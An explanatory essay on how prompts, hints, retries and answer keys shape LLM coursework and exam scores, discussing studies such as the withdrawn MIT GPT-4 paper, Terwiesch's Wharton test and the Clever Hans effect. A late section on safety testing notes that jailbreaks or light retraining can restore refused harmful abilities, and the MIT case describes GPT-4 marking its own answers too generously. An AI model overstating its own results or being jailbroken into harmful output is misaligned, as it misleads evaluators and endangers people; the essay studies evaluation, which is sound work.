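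The paper gives no overall mark for single attempts, but its component scores show the range that mark must fall in. With typed questions and one attempt, every component was between 2.3 and 5.4 points lower. A course total is a weighted average of its components, so the total would be between about 77% and 80% whatever the weights, and a student who only copied and pasted would still have passed comfortably.

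### Near-full marks leave little to gain

A larger group at the same university then tried the low-effort approach on newer models. Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026), in *Low Effort, High Grades?*, gave six models 24 assignment questions from courses in introductory programming, numerical methods and algorithms. The prompt was just the question and a request for the final solution in a standard format. Overall scores ranged from 93.08% for GPT-4o to 98.47% for GPT-5-Thinking. All six models got full marks on the programming tasks. Most of the marks they lost were on short conceptual questions, where they scored between 87% and 97%.

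In the two courses where screenshots and typed text could be compared, neither consistently led to higher scores. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misread an equation or a number in an image, but the more recent models seldom did. The sample is only 24 questions. If they count equally, one wrong answer lowers a model's score by about 4 points, which is most of the gap between the top and bottom models, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Newer models have since replaced all six.

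Scores rose in physics too. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, tested models on exam-style problems at University College London. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored about 85% in classical mechanics, 85% in quantum mechanics and 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, on a subset of the same problems, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 99%, 100% and 98%. Every prompt told the model to answer as a "top physics student" and to reason step by step, so the study cannot show whether those instructions helped, though they could hardly have helped by the end.

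The Durham results give a rough idea of how much prompts might still help. Engineered prompts recovered about a quarter of the marks that GPT-3.5 had lost and a third of those that GPT-4 had lost. If a prompt recovered a third of the marks that GPT-5-Thinking lost at Illinois, the model's score would rise by half a point.

Some coursework is harder for current models. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a course on interactive data visualization, a topic they thought would be rare in training data. Each question had four options, any number of which could be correct. They tried twelve prompts, one for each combination of persona (none, student or professor), explanation (requested or not) and lecture slides (included or not).

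Without the slides, GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 66% of the questions fully right, and the personas had no consistent effect. Telling it to act as a student lowered its score by 11 percentage points (eight of the 70 questions) when the prompt asked only for answers, but raised it by 7 points (five questions) when the prompt also asked for explanations. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers measured only for the smaller models.

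Adding the slides, by contrast, raised GPT-5.2's score to between 81% and 87%. But the researchers had written the questions from those slides, so adding them gave the model subject knowledge, much as an instructor's hint does. The two smallest models mostly did worse with the slides, apparently because they could not pick out the relevant part.

### Steady totals, unsteady answers

A total can stay almost the same while many of the answers behind it change. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, once in the original Persian and once in English. Suppose a model gets $b$ of $n$ questions right only in English and $c$ right only in Persian. Then

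$$\text{change in total} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{share of answers that flip} = \frac{b + c}{n}.$$

For GPT-5, $b$ was 34 and $c$ was 28. Its total differed by only 1.4 points between the two languages, but 14.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Across the four models, the totals differed between languages by at most 2.5 points, while between 14% and 20% of the answers flipped. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these answers would have flipped even if asked again in the same language. Whether a question included a figure affected the total much more than the language did. GPT-5 got 84% of the text-only questions right and 73% of those with figures.

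Rewording a question does not always flip as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT models on puzzles about the order of things in a line. Shuffling the statements changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements as well, for example from "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9 points and GPT-5's by a further 11. Exam questions phrased in an unusual direction could therefore lower a model's mark, and adding more questions of the same kind would not average out the effect.

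Researchers disagree about whether better models are less sensitive to wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a reworded problem for which Phi-4, a small model, replied that there was not enough information, although the answer was still 188 mm. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are sensitive to prompts in qualitatively the same way as smaller ones.

This is compatible with the steady marks on undergraduate coursework if flips occur mainly on questions that a model can only sometimes solve. The human check by Hua and colleagues supports that reading. With Gemma-2, changing the prompt left the verdict unchanged on 86% of the school science questions but only 52% of the much harder GPQA Diamond questions. As models improve, fewer undergraduate questions are hard enough for the wording to decide the result. If a teacher tries one of the remaining hard questions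 on a chatbot once and it fails, a student may still get the right answer by rewording the question or asking again.

### Agents that take the course

In all these studies, a person still had to give the model the questions. Even the "lazy student" at Illinois had to upload each question, ask for the project reports one section at a time and format the answers so the course would accept them. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions such as opening web pages and submitting forms, can do this work. Einstein, an agent released in February 2026, is meant to take whole online courses from one instruction.

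When a student tells an agent to take a statistics course, the agent finds each quiz, gives the questions to the model and submits the answers, so the student doesn't control how the questions are worded. If the agent can also open the lecture notes and resubmit homework that the website marks wrong, the student gets two of the advantages behind ChatGPT's 82% at Illinois without asking for them. The grade would then be very weak evidence of the student's prompting skill.

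## When does a teacher's hint supply the answer?

How much a teacher's hint changes the meaning of a grade depends on how much of the answer it contains, and so on how much it leaves the model to work out. The same is true of automatic feedback. An agent that resubmits homework whenever the course website marks it wrong is getting help, because it learns that a particular answer is incorrect. That gives away the answer to a true-or-false question but helps very little with a proof.

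### Seven kinds of help with one question

Terwiesch (2023), in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, tried ChatGPT on questions from his own final exam in operations management at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. One question is about a voting kiosk. Voters arrive at random, ten an hour on average, and each spends about five minutes at the kiosk. How long does a voter wait before casting a vote? The kiosk is busy for only 50 minutes in the hour, so a beginner might expect hardly any wait. But random arrivals bunch together, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives

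$$\text{average wait} = \text{service time} \times \frac{u}{1-u} = 5 \times \frac{5/6}{1/6} = 25 \text{ minutes},$$

where $u$ is the share of the time that the kiosk is busy.

A person could help a model with this question in at least seven ways. The table orders them by how much of the answer they give away, from least to most.

| Help | With the kiosk question | What a right answer then shows about the model | What the helper needs |
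|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a file | Typing out a scanned page | It can solve the problem as set | To be able to read |
| Restating the task | "Find the time in line, not counting the time at the kiosk" | It can solve the problem once the request is clear | To understand what the question asks |
| Asking again | Sending the same question and keeping the new answer | It can solve the problem some of the time | Nothing |
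| Saying "that is wrong" | Sending those words after a wrong answer | It can reach the answer in a few attempts | The answer key |
| Naming the error | "You found how long the kiosk is busy, not how long a voter waits" | It can repair a fault that somebody else found | To be able to diagnose a wrong solution |
| Showing a parallel solution | The full working for a queue at a bank | It can carry a method over to a new case | To know which method applies |
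| Giving a step | "Multiply the service time by u/(1 − u)" | It can put numbers into a formula | To be able to solve the problem |

A hint's length is a poor guide to its place in the table. Typing out a ten-page exam paper gives nothing away, but the three-word hint "use queueing theory" gives away the method, and choosing the method is much of what the kiosk question tests. The order can also change with the question. On a true-or-false question, "that is wrong" belongs at the bottom of the table, next to giving the answer.

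A teacher who pastes in only the relevant worked example has chosen it for the model. A student who knows nothing about queues could paste in every worked example from the course, but then the model would have to find the relevant one.

Asking a model the same question again is harmless only if the helper does so whether the first answer was right or wrong. A helper who says "try again" only after wrong answers is using the answer key, and the model could infer from the message that its answer was wrong. Even if the model inferred nothing, the helper would still be choosing which answer to score.

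### What "that is wrong" is worth

Suppose a question has five options and a guesser knows nothing about the subject. The chance of a right answer is 20%. If the guesser hears "that is wrong" and picks one of the other four, the chance of being right by the second attempt is

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

Each further retry adds another 20 points, and the fifth attempt cannot fail. A guesser who forgets which options it has already tried does worse, but still improves quickly:

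| Attempts allowed | Never repeats an option | Guesses afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 80% | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 five-option questions and guesses the other 40. It can expect to score 68 without help. With one retry on each wrong answer it can expect 76, and with four retries it gets full marks, although it still knows only 60 of the answers.

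A little information theory shows why the same remark is worth so much less on other questions. If $N$ answers are equally likely, finding the right one takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and ruling one out supplies

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{N-1} \text{ bits}.$$

Telling a model "that is wrong" rules out one answer. If the question has two options, this supplies the one bit needed to identify the right answer. With five options, it supplies about 0.32 of the 2.32 bits needed. If the answer could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, it supplies about 0.001 of the 10 bits needed, so a model that answers correctly after one such hint has almost certainly done more than guess.

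Real models rarely treat all answers as equally likely, though. A model that has done nearly everything right on the kiosk question may have narrowed the answer to 25 or 30 minutes, depending on whether to include the time at the kiosk. Telling it that 30 is wrong then settles only that last point, since the model has already worked out the rest.

### The horse that could do arithmetic

In the early 1900s a retired German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans. Asked what date the following Friday would be if the eighth of the month fell on a Tuesday, Hans tapped his hoof eleven times. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and several teachers, concluded that von Osten was not using tricks.

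The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the questioner, fitted Hans with blinders, and varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Other questioners could also get right answers, which made fraud by von Osten unlikely. But Hans answered reliably only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. He got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

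Pfungst found that questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and Pfungst gave the same signals himself even when he tried to suppress them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applied the Clever Hans story to chatbots in a 2024 essay on whether language models can reason and plan. He argued that when a person who knows the right answer keeps prompting until it appears, the model may only be guessing while the person steers it. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relays a broader version of the argument, that prompt engineering in general is a sophisticated Clever Hans effect.

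The broader version goes too far. Someone who asks a model to work step by step, before seeing any answer, isn't steering it towards a solution they already know. Hans also had a much easier task than a chatbot that has to write out a solution. He only had to keep tapping until he got a signal to stop, so the signal could supply the entire answer, whereas a raised eyebrow could not convey a page of queueing theory. Kambhampati's comparison fits best when there are few possible answers, or when a helper allows many attempts and stops at the right one.

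### How GPT-4 got 100% at MIT

A computer program can also act as the questioner. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) covered 4,550 questions from the courses required for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported a perfect score for GPT-4 on a test set of 288 questions without images.

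GPT-4 reached the perfect score in stages. It first answered each question without examples and marked its own answers against the official solutions, scoring 90%. The researchers then retried the questions that had not received full marks, this time with worked examples in the prompt, which brought the total to 93%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 95%, and having GPT-4 criticize its own answers raised it to 97%. Finally, they told GPT-4 to answer as various experts in the subject, and it reached 100%. At each stage, the researchers used the answer key to determine which questions GPT-4 would try again.

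Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon published an objection, *What follows is a critical analysis*, which compared GPT-4 to a student who receives the answers just before the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reprinted much of their evidence, including parts of the researchers' code, in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023).

For each of three experts, the code tried three prompts and, if all three failed, two rounds of self-criticism, so it could mark up to fifteen answers per question. It stopped when it reached the right answer, which is in effect what Hans's questioners had done. One of the self-criticism prompts stated that GPT-4's previous answer was incorrect. The critics pointed out that this right-or-wrong feedback was enough to produce correct answers even if no prompt contained a solution, especially on the multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of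 the test. Fifteen independent guesses at a five-option question would include the right one about 96% of the time.

Some prompts did contain solutions. For its worked examples, the program searched the collection for the most similar questions and pasted them into the prompt with their official answers. The test set included 14 duplicates or near-duplicates, and the critics found worked examples that were nearly or exactly the same as the question GPT-4 was supposed to solve. In those cases, the prompt gave GPT-4 the answer itself instead of a parallel solution, the second-highest rung of the ladder.

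The critics also found at least ten questions that nobody could have answered from the information given. One was a variation on "problem 2", which was missing. An honest score could not have been higher than 278 out of 288, or about 96.5%. Another bug swapped two inputs in the prompt without examples, so the exam question appeared where the expert's name should have been, and the name appeared as the question for GPT-4 to answer.

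GPT-4's marking of its own answers may have been a larger problem than leaks or retries. Chowdhuri and colleagues ran the questions again without examples or retries and had people mark the answers. Of the first 96, about 58% were right and 32% wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly right. Zhang and colleagues had reported 90% at the corresponding stage. Neither figure includes retries, so retries cannot explain the gap. More likely, GPT-4 marked its own work too generously, but 96 provisional marks from part of the test set are not enough to confirm this.

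One of the researchers, Iddo Drori, withdrew the paper on 24 June, nine days after posting it. The withdrawal notice cites a lack of permission to release the data and does not mention the method. In a statement the same day, quoted by Wccftech (2023), three MIT professors on the paper said that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. They also said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many of his co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting.

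Current models have made the paper's conclusion much more believable. In August 2026 an MIT committee reported that AI could produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum". That is not evidence that the 2023 test was sound, because its method would have given a weak model a high score too.

### Hints at Wharton, and help that nobody typed

Terwiesch used far fewer retries and reported what he typed, so his results are easier to interpret. He concluded that ChatGPT was remarkably good at correcting its answers after a hint from a human expert, but his two examples offer only limited support for this.

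On the kiosk question, ChatGPT first answered that voters would wait 50 minutes, confusing the wait with the time the kiosk was busy. Terwiesch graded that answer in the C range. He asked again, adding the words "using queuing analysis". ChatGPT found a formula, got muddled applying it, and suggested running a simulation. He then asked for another answer without adding any information, and ChatGPT gave 30 minutes. That figure includes the five minutes at the kiosk, but he thought the answer was worth a B.

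The next day, Terwiesch asked the original question without the hint, and ChatGPT got it right immediately. He wrote that either it could learn from past feedback or he had been lucky. If he had continued the old conversation, his hint was still part of the prompt. If he had started a new one, luck is more likely, because ChatGPT at that time carried nothing over between conversations. In that case, ChatGPT had succeeded, more or less, in one of two attempts with the hint and in one of two without it, which is no evidence that the hint helped.

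The other question asked for the bottleneck in a cranberry plant, meaning the step with the least capacity relative to its workload. Of the 1,500 barrels arriving each hour, 70% were wet berries, which had to pass through a dryer with a capacity of 600 barrels an hour. ChatGPT correctly named the dryer, but it ignored the mix of wet and dry berries and calculated that the unloading docks could handle 300 barrels an hour instead of 2,812.5. Terwiesch gave the answer a C, then reminded ChatGPT to distinguish between dry and wet berries.

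The second answer made the distinction and earned a B-. It also repeated the mistake about the docks. It named the destoning machines as the bottleneck for dry berries, even though it had calculated their capacity as 4,500 barrels an hour, the joint highest in the plant. It then concluded that the bottleneck depended on the mix, which the question had stated. The first answer had at least named the right machine without qualification. Terwiesch had himself supplied the distinction, which was much of what he rewarded in the second answer.

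His overall grade for ChatGPT, a B to B-, probably does not depend on the hints. The other three answers each got an A+, and if all five questions count equally, the grades before any hints average slightly above a B.

A person can also help after the model has answered. Malinka, Perešíni and colleagues (2023), in *On the Educational Impact of ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT on four computer security courses at Brno University of Technology. For one multiple-choice test, they compared copying its answers with having a person with basic knowledge of the subject interpret them. That person read ChatGPT's explanations, which were often long and sometimes contradictory, and used only the parts that seemed valid.

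Interpreting the model's answers, rather than copying them, improved the marks considerably. Copying led to a narrow fail in the course, where the test counted for 60% of the grade. The marking scheme made the person's judgment unusually valuable, because a question could have several correct options and selecting even one incorrect option made the mark for the whole question negative. A person who knew just enough to reject one doubtful option could therefore gain marks instead of losing them.

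In that condition, the helper can decide which parts of the output to submit without typing any hints, and a transcript of the conversation would then look like an unassisted run. To find out where the marks came from, a researcher therefore has to record what people do with the answers as well as what they type.

### Removing an obstacle or changing the test

Long before chatbots, schools had to decide which kinds of help are fair. Testing specialists distinguish between accommodations, which remove an obstacle unrelated to what the test measures, and modifications, which change what it measures. Large print for a pupil with poor eyesight is an accommodation, and so is reading a mathematics problem aloud to a pupil with dyslexia. Reading the passage aloud in a reading test is a modification, because the pupil no longer has to read it.

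Whether a change to a question is an accommodation or a modification therefore depends on what the question is meant to test. Typing out a circuit diagram as a list of components is an accommodation if the question tests calculation, but a modification if it tests whether students can read diagrams. Renaming the numerals in the McGill study could count as either.

One can check such judgments with data, because an accommodation should help people who face the obstacle much more than people who do not. Large print, for example, should do little for pupils with good eyesight. If extra time raises everybody's score by the same amount, the test was partly measuring speed. For chatbots, one could give a typed version of an exam to one model that reads images well and another that reads them badly. If only the weaker image reader improves, typing probably removed an obstacle. If both improve by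 the same amount, the typed version may contain extra information, such as a value that students were supposed to read off a graph.

### Counting hints instead of forbidding them

Dynamic assessment treats help as part of the test. Its best-known source is the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He described two children who performed like eight-year-olds when they worked alone. With help, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other got only as far as problems for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky thought a test without help had missed an important difference between them.

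In the 1980s the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed a version that is easy to score. A child who is stuck gets hints from a fixed list, which starts with a vague hint and becomes more specific until the last one practically gives the solution. The score is the number of hints the child needs. The child then tries related problems, and the examiner counts the hints again to see how much of the learning carries over.

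Defenders of assisted runs can make a similar case for chatbots. The hint "Use queueing theory" would be useless to somebody who had never studied it. ChatGPT's answer of 30 minutes required two formulas and a unit conversion that Terwiesch had not mentioned, so the model must have supplied them itself. Giving it the same score as a model that could not use the hint would hide that difference. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Drori (2023) made a related argument, suggesting that because people learn from examples and correct their mistakes, it makes sense to allow models worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and several attempts at correcting themselves.

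The case is sound within limits, because a right answer after a hint is evidence that the model can do the part of the problem the hint didn't supply. The MIT study went beyond this principle by using an answer key to decide when to stop prompting the model. A student who checks her own work doesn't have an answer key.

But counting hints does not remove the problem of guessing. Suppose a five-option question is worth four points without a hint, three after one hint, and so on down to zero after four. A guesser who ignores every hint but never repeats an option can expect

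$$\frac{4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0}{5} = 2$$

points out of four. Half marks on such a test would be consistent with knowing nothing. The hints also need to come from a fixed list. In most chatbot studies, the helper composes them after reading the wrong answer, so "two hints" may mean two vague reminders for one model and most of a solution for another.

The part about learning applies least well to chatbots. Campione and Brown reported that the number of hints a child needed helped to predict later progress, even after accounting for IQ. Their explanation depends on the child retaining something the next day. A chatbot can apply an earlier hint to a new question in the same conversation because the hint is still in the prompt, but it loses the hint in a new conversation unless the product stores notes from earlier ones. A hint count can therefore describe how much help a model needs on a certain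 kind of question, but using it to predict how the model will improve would require separate evidence.

### Finding out what the help did

Researchers who want to explain a chatbot's gain can copy the conversation up to the wrong answer, then continue each copy differently. Pfungst and Campione could not do this with their subjects. A child, for example, cannot be returned to the state they were in before they heard a hint.

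Say a model gets 40 questions wrong, and a teacher's hints lead it to the right answer on 26 of them. The researchers go back to the same 40 wrong answers and try three other ways of continuing. The numbers here are invented:

| What the model receives after its wrong answer | Questions it then gets right |
|---|---|
| The same question again | 10 of 40 |
| A true but irrelevant hint of similar length | 11 of 40 |
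| A hint from someone who does not know the answer | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher's hint | 26 of 40 |

The plain retry shows that 10 of the 26 successes could be due to chance. The irrelevant hint, perhaps a fact about the history of voting machines, tests whether any extra message helps by prompting the model to reconsider its answer. It produces only one more success than the plain retry, a difference well within the noise.

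The helper who doesn't know the answer serves the same purpose as Pfungst's uninformed questioners. A student from another department could suggest checking the units or reading the question again. She should write her hint without seeing the answer key or knowing whether the first answer was wrong. In this example, such general advice raises the score by about five questions more than the irrelevant hint does. The remaining ten questions are the best estimate of what the teacher's knowledge of the subject added. Each condition would need several runs, since differences this small could easily change between runs.

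A test like this can also support a claim of ability. Rico, a border collie, seemed to know the names of more than 200 objects. To rule out a Clever Hans effect, researchers had his owner ask for objects kept in another room, so that the owner could not signal to Rico as he chose. He brought back the right one 37 times out of 40. The equivalent for a chatbot is to write the hint before anyone has seen the model's answer, then allow one attempt and count it whether it is right or wrong.

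To find out how much of the solution the teacher's hints contained, the researchers can give the same hints to a much weaker model. Suppose it gets only two of the 40 questions right when it retries without hints. If it gets 25 right with them, the hints contained most of what it needed. If it gets three right, they were useful only to a model that could already do the rest. The lecture slides in the data visualization study were the second kind of help, since they raised GPT-5.2's score but mostly didn't raise the scores of the two smallest models.

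Researchers should also challenge the answers that were right. Pfungst's critics observed that he never managed to make Hans give wrong answers by deliberately giving the wrong signals, which would have been a direct test of his explanation. A researcher can try this with a chatbot in one sentence, by telling it that a right answer is wrong. If the model got 60 of 100 questions right and abandons 12 of those answers when challenged, it is partly following the challenger's opinion. If a student without the answer key challenged all 100 answers, the model might correct 10 of the 40 wrong ones and abandon 12 of the 60 right ones, lowering her mark from 60 to 58.

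## Is a test without help fair to the model?

Controls like these stop a model from getting credit for what a helper knew. A model can also get too little credit if it loses marks for reasons unrelated to the subject.

The case for prompting is that a good prompt can help a model without giving it any subject knowledge. At EPFL, GPT-4 gained 9 points when researchers asked it to reason step by step. The request contained no physics or mathematics and did not change the model's internal settings, so GPT-4 already had whatever knowledge it used to solve the extra questions. On this view, its lower score was misleading, as students' scores would be if an examiner banned rough work.

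Giving the model only the question is not neutral either. Harding and Sharadin note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that companies often insert their own instructions before the user's first message. A researcher who adds nothing to the question may still be testing the model with a prompt the company wrote.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists separate competence, meaning what a person or system knows, from performance, meaning what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. If a native speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", listeners still assume she knows the past tense of "swim".

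Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines usually ignore the distinction between performance and competence, although psychologists who study infants rely on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may only have poor control of their hands. In a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

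Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak English would have been.

Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. Some programs that had to pick from a fixed list of labels confidently called a meaningless pattern of stripes and swirls a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people's choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict. The answer format therefore caused part of what had looked like a bizarre failure of vision.

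A chatbot taking an exam can face obstacles of this kind, such as a convention that the lecturer explained in week two but that isn't stated in the question paper. Telling the model the convention is an accommodation, while telling it the method would be a modification. The puppet show is also an accommodation, because it tests what infants know about gravity without teaching them about it.

Earlier research had found that language models were less reliable than people at handling sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The dogs that the cat near the doors chases are hungry". To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to remember "dogs" after reading "cat" and "doors". The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen found that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

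Lampinen gave large models a short prompt containing much less material than people had received in their training. The models then did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The prompt may have taught the models something about the task as well as reminding them of what they knew, but practice may have done the same for the people.

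### Obstacles hurt weaker models more

Psychologists use the term "task demand" for a difficulty in a task that is separate from the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish task demands from ordinary difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder in the ordinary sense, while putting the sums into stories about shopping adds a task demand, because the candidate also has to interpret the story.

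Researchers tested models on the same abilities in more and less demanding ways. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people first think the coat costs $3, but the answer is $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write an answer, while in the less demanding one, the researchers checked whether it gave a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

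The less demanding versions produced higher scores in all four areas tested, and the gap was largest for models that were small or had little training. Guessing could explain some of the gap on the coat puzzle, since a model that picks at random between two answers will often be right, while one that writes a random number almost never will. But guessing can't explain the gap on grammar, where both versions offered two choices.

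If exams work the same way, testing without help will understate a weak model's ability more than a strong one's and exaggerate the gap between them. That would be consistent with coursework, where prompts have affected marks less and less since 2023.

### A prompt with half the solution in it

All this assumes that we can say what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has an ability if there are some conditions, including some prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition best explains its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions.

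One proposed test of whether a model is trying to answer a question is to vary the question and see how the answer changes. A model asked for 23 + 34 should answer 57. Its answer should change if the question becomes 24 + 34, but not if "+" is replaced with "plus".

The account allows researchers to search for a good prompt, so it needs a way to exclude prompts that contain the answer. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if 34 were changed to 35. The result doesn't count as evidence that the model can add, because the model is just following the instruction.

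A prompt with half the solution in it is harder to exclude. Take the voting kiosk again, where ten voters an hour arrive at random, each needs about five minutes, and the average wait is 25 minutes. The prompt includes the hint "multiply the service time by u/(1 − u)", where u is the share of the time that the kiosk is busy. One can then change the question or the hint:

| Change | Answer from a model that can solve queueing problems | Answer from a model that only follows the hint |
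|---|---|---|
| "How long is the average wait?" becomes "How long do voters queue on average?" | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Eight voters an hour arrive instead of ten | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A voter arrives exactly every six minutes and takes exactly five | No wait | 25 minutes |
| The hint becomes "multiply the service time by u" | 25 minutes | About 4 minutes |

A model that only follows the hint passes the first two checks. It responds to changes that matter and ignores one that doesn't, so it would seem to be working through the problem. The other two checks show that it is only following the hint, because the formula in the prompt gives a wrong answer there.

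Harding and Sharadin say that testers must look for changes on which rival explanations predict different outputs, so their account can handle this prompt. But someone needs to know queueing theory to think of the right changes. A model that passes only the first two can apply a formula that someone else has chosen, which is a real ability but a smaller one than the exam question tests.

### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

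In safety testing, underestimating a model can be a worse error than overestimating it. If a test understates a model's ability to write effective phishing emails or design toxic molecules, a company may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Criminals can try as many prompts as they like and need only one that works. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest that for some harmful abilities, a single setting in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern, whereas an exam candidate has to succeed reliably.

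Models also learn to refuse some requests. Developers train them on people's judgments of their answers, which makes them produce hate speech, for example, in far fewer situations. The models usually keep the ability, and carefully written prompts known as jailbreaks, or a little further training, can bring the behavior back. A tester who asked once and recorded the refusal as a failure would give the model a score near zero for something it can do.

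Safety evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means finding the conditions under which a model shows an ability it already has. Sometimes they also retrain the model. Harding and Sharadin treat success after a small amount of retraining as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability, and suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. With enough retraining, though, the evaluators would be teaching the model something new.

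Testing a model with a single standard setup can understate its mathematical ability. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Winning an IMO Gold Medal with Prompt Engineering*, the model scored 13 out of 42, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Other researchers then got the same model to score at least 35, enough for gold, using a procedure that had it check its proofs repeatedly. Unless their prompts contained hints about particular problems, the model supplied the mathematics that earned the extra marks.

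Google DeepMind made a more direct comparison in early 2026 between Aletheia and Deep Think, two of its systems that used the same underlying model. The researchers chose 13 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because Aletheia had already solved them, which favors Aletheia in the comparison. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia. Still, testing only Deep Think would have missed five solutions that the same model could produce.

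These problems are much harder than undergraduate coursework, on which the best models lose few marks. The mathematical results don't show how large the gap is for dangerous abilities.

### Students get one attempt and no coach

A lecturer might answer that students have performance problems too. They misread questions, panic, and run out of time, and examiners don't restore the lost marks even if they knew the material. Nobody tells students during the exam to reason step by step. If a model's grade is to mean the same as a student's, the model should also get only one attempt.

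This is right about anything that happens after the exam begins. A class rank compares people who sat the same paper under the same conditions, so a model that had three attempts can't properly be given one. Fairness to the model doesn't matter to a lecturer who wants to know what a cheating student could hand in.

Students get a whole term of help before the exam. They learn which conventions the course uses, how much working the lecturer expects, and what last year's paper looked like. A model given only the question has none of this, just as the models in the nested-grammar research lacked the practice that people had been through. The closest equivalent would be to give the model what everyone in the class had before the exam, and no further help during it.

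Models should also be compared with actual students. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for scoring non-human performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Few examiners have checked how many of their students would answer two wordings of a question differently, so the same inconsistency in a model doesn't by itself show that it fails to understand the question.

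### When prompting counts as elicitation

Prompting can reasonably count as bringing out ability the model already has if the researchers fix the prompt before the test, use it for every question, write it without seeing the answers, and keep subject content out of it. "Show your working, check it, and state the final answer with units" meets all four conditions. "Remember that random arrivals bunch together" fails at least the last.

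Fixing the prompt in advance matters even when the wording is harmless. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever prompt it gets. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

If researchers try eight prompts on the exam and report the best result, they can expect a score of about 76 or 77, even though none of the prompts had any effect. They can avoid this inflated score by choosing the prompt on practice questions and then running it once on the exam.

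Using the same prompt for every question prevents a helper from tailoring hints to the model's mistakes, as the McGill helpers did. Researchers could still tune a separate prompt for each model, again on practice questions. Harding and Sharadin think each model should get the conditions that suit it best, because the same wording may hold back one model but not another.

If the person writing the prompt hasn't seen the answers, they can't accidentally include clues. For example, someone who knows that half the class forgot to convert minutes to hours may add a general reminder about units, which will help the model more on that exam than on most others.

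The ban on subject content is the hardest condition to apply. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's statement that, for the 2025 Olympiad, it gave a version of Gemini a collection of worked solutions and some general hints on approaching Olympiad problems. That is subject content, even if it was the same for all six problems and nobody had seen the answers. Human contestants also spend years studying worked solutions and collecting hints, so the comparison with them isn't obviously unfair. But the result shows what Gemini could do with a set of notes, so the test was closer to an open-book exam.

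### What a study has to report

Readers can judge these conditions only if the researchers say what they did. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in a series of posts in July 2025, just after the Olympiad. He wrote that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and how people report the results, though it is tempting to treat capability as a single quantity.

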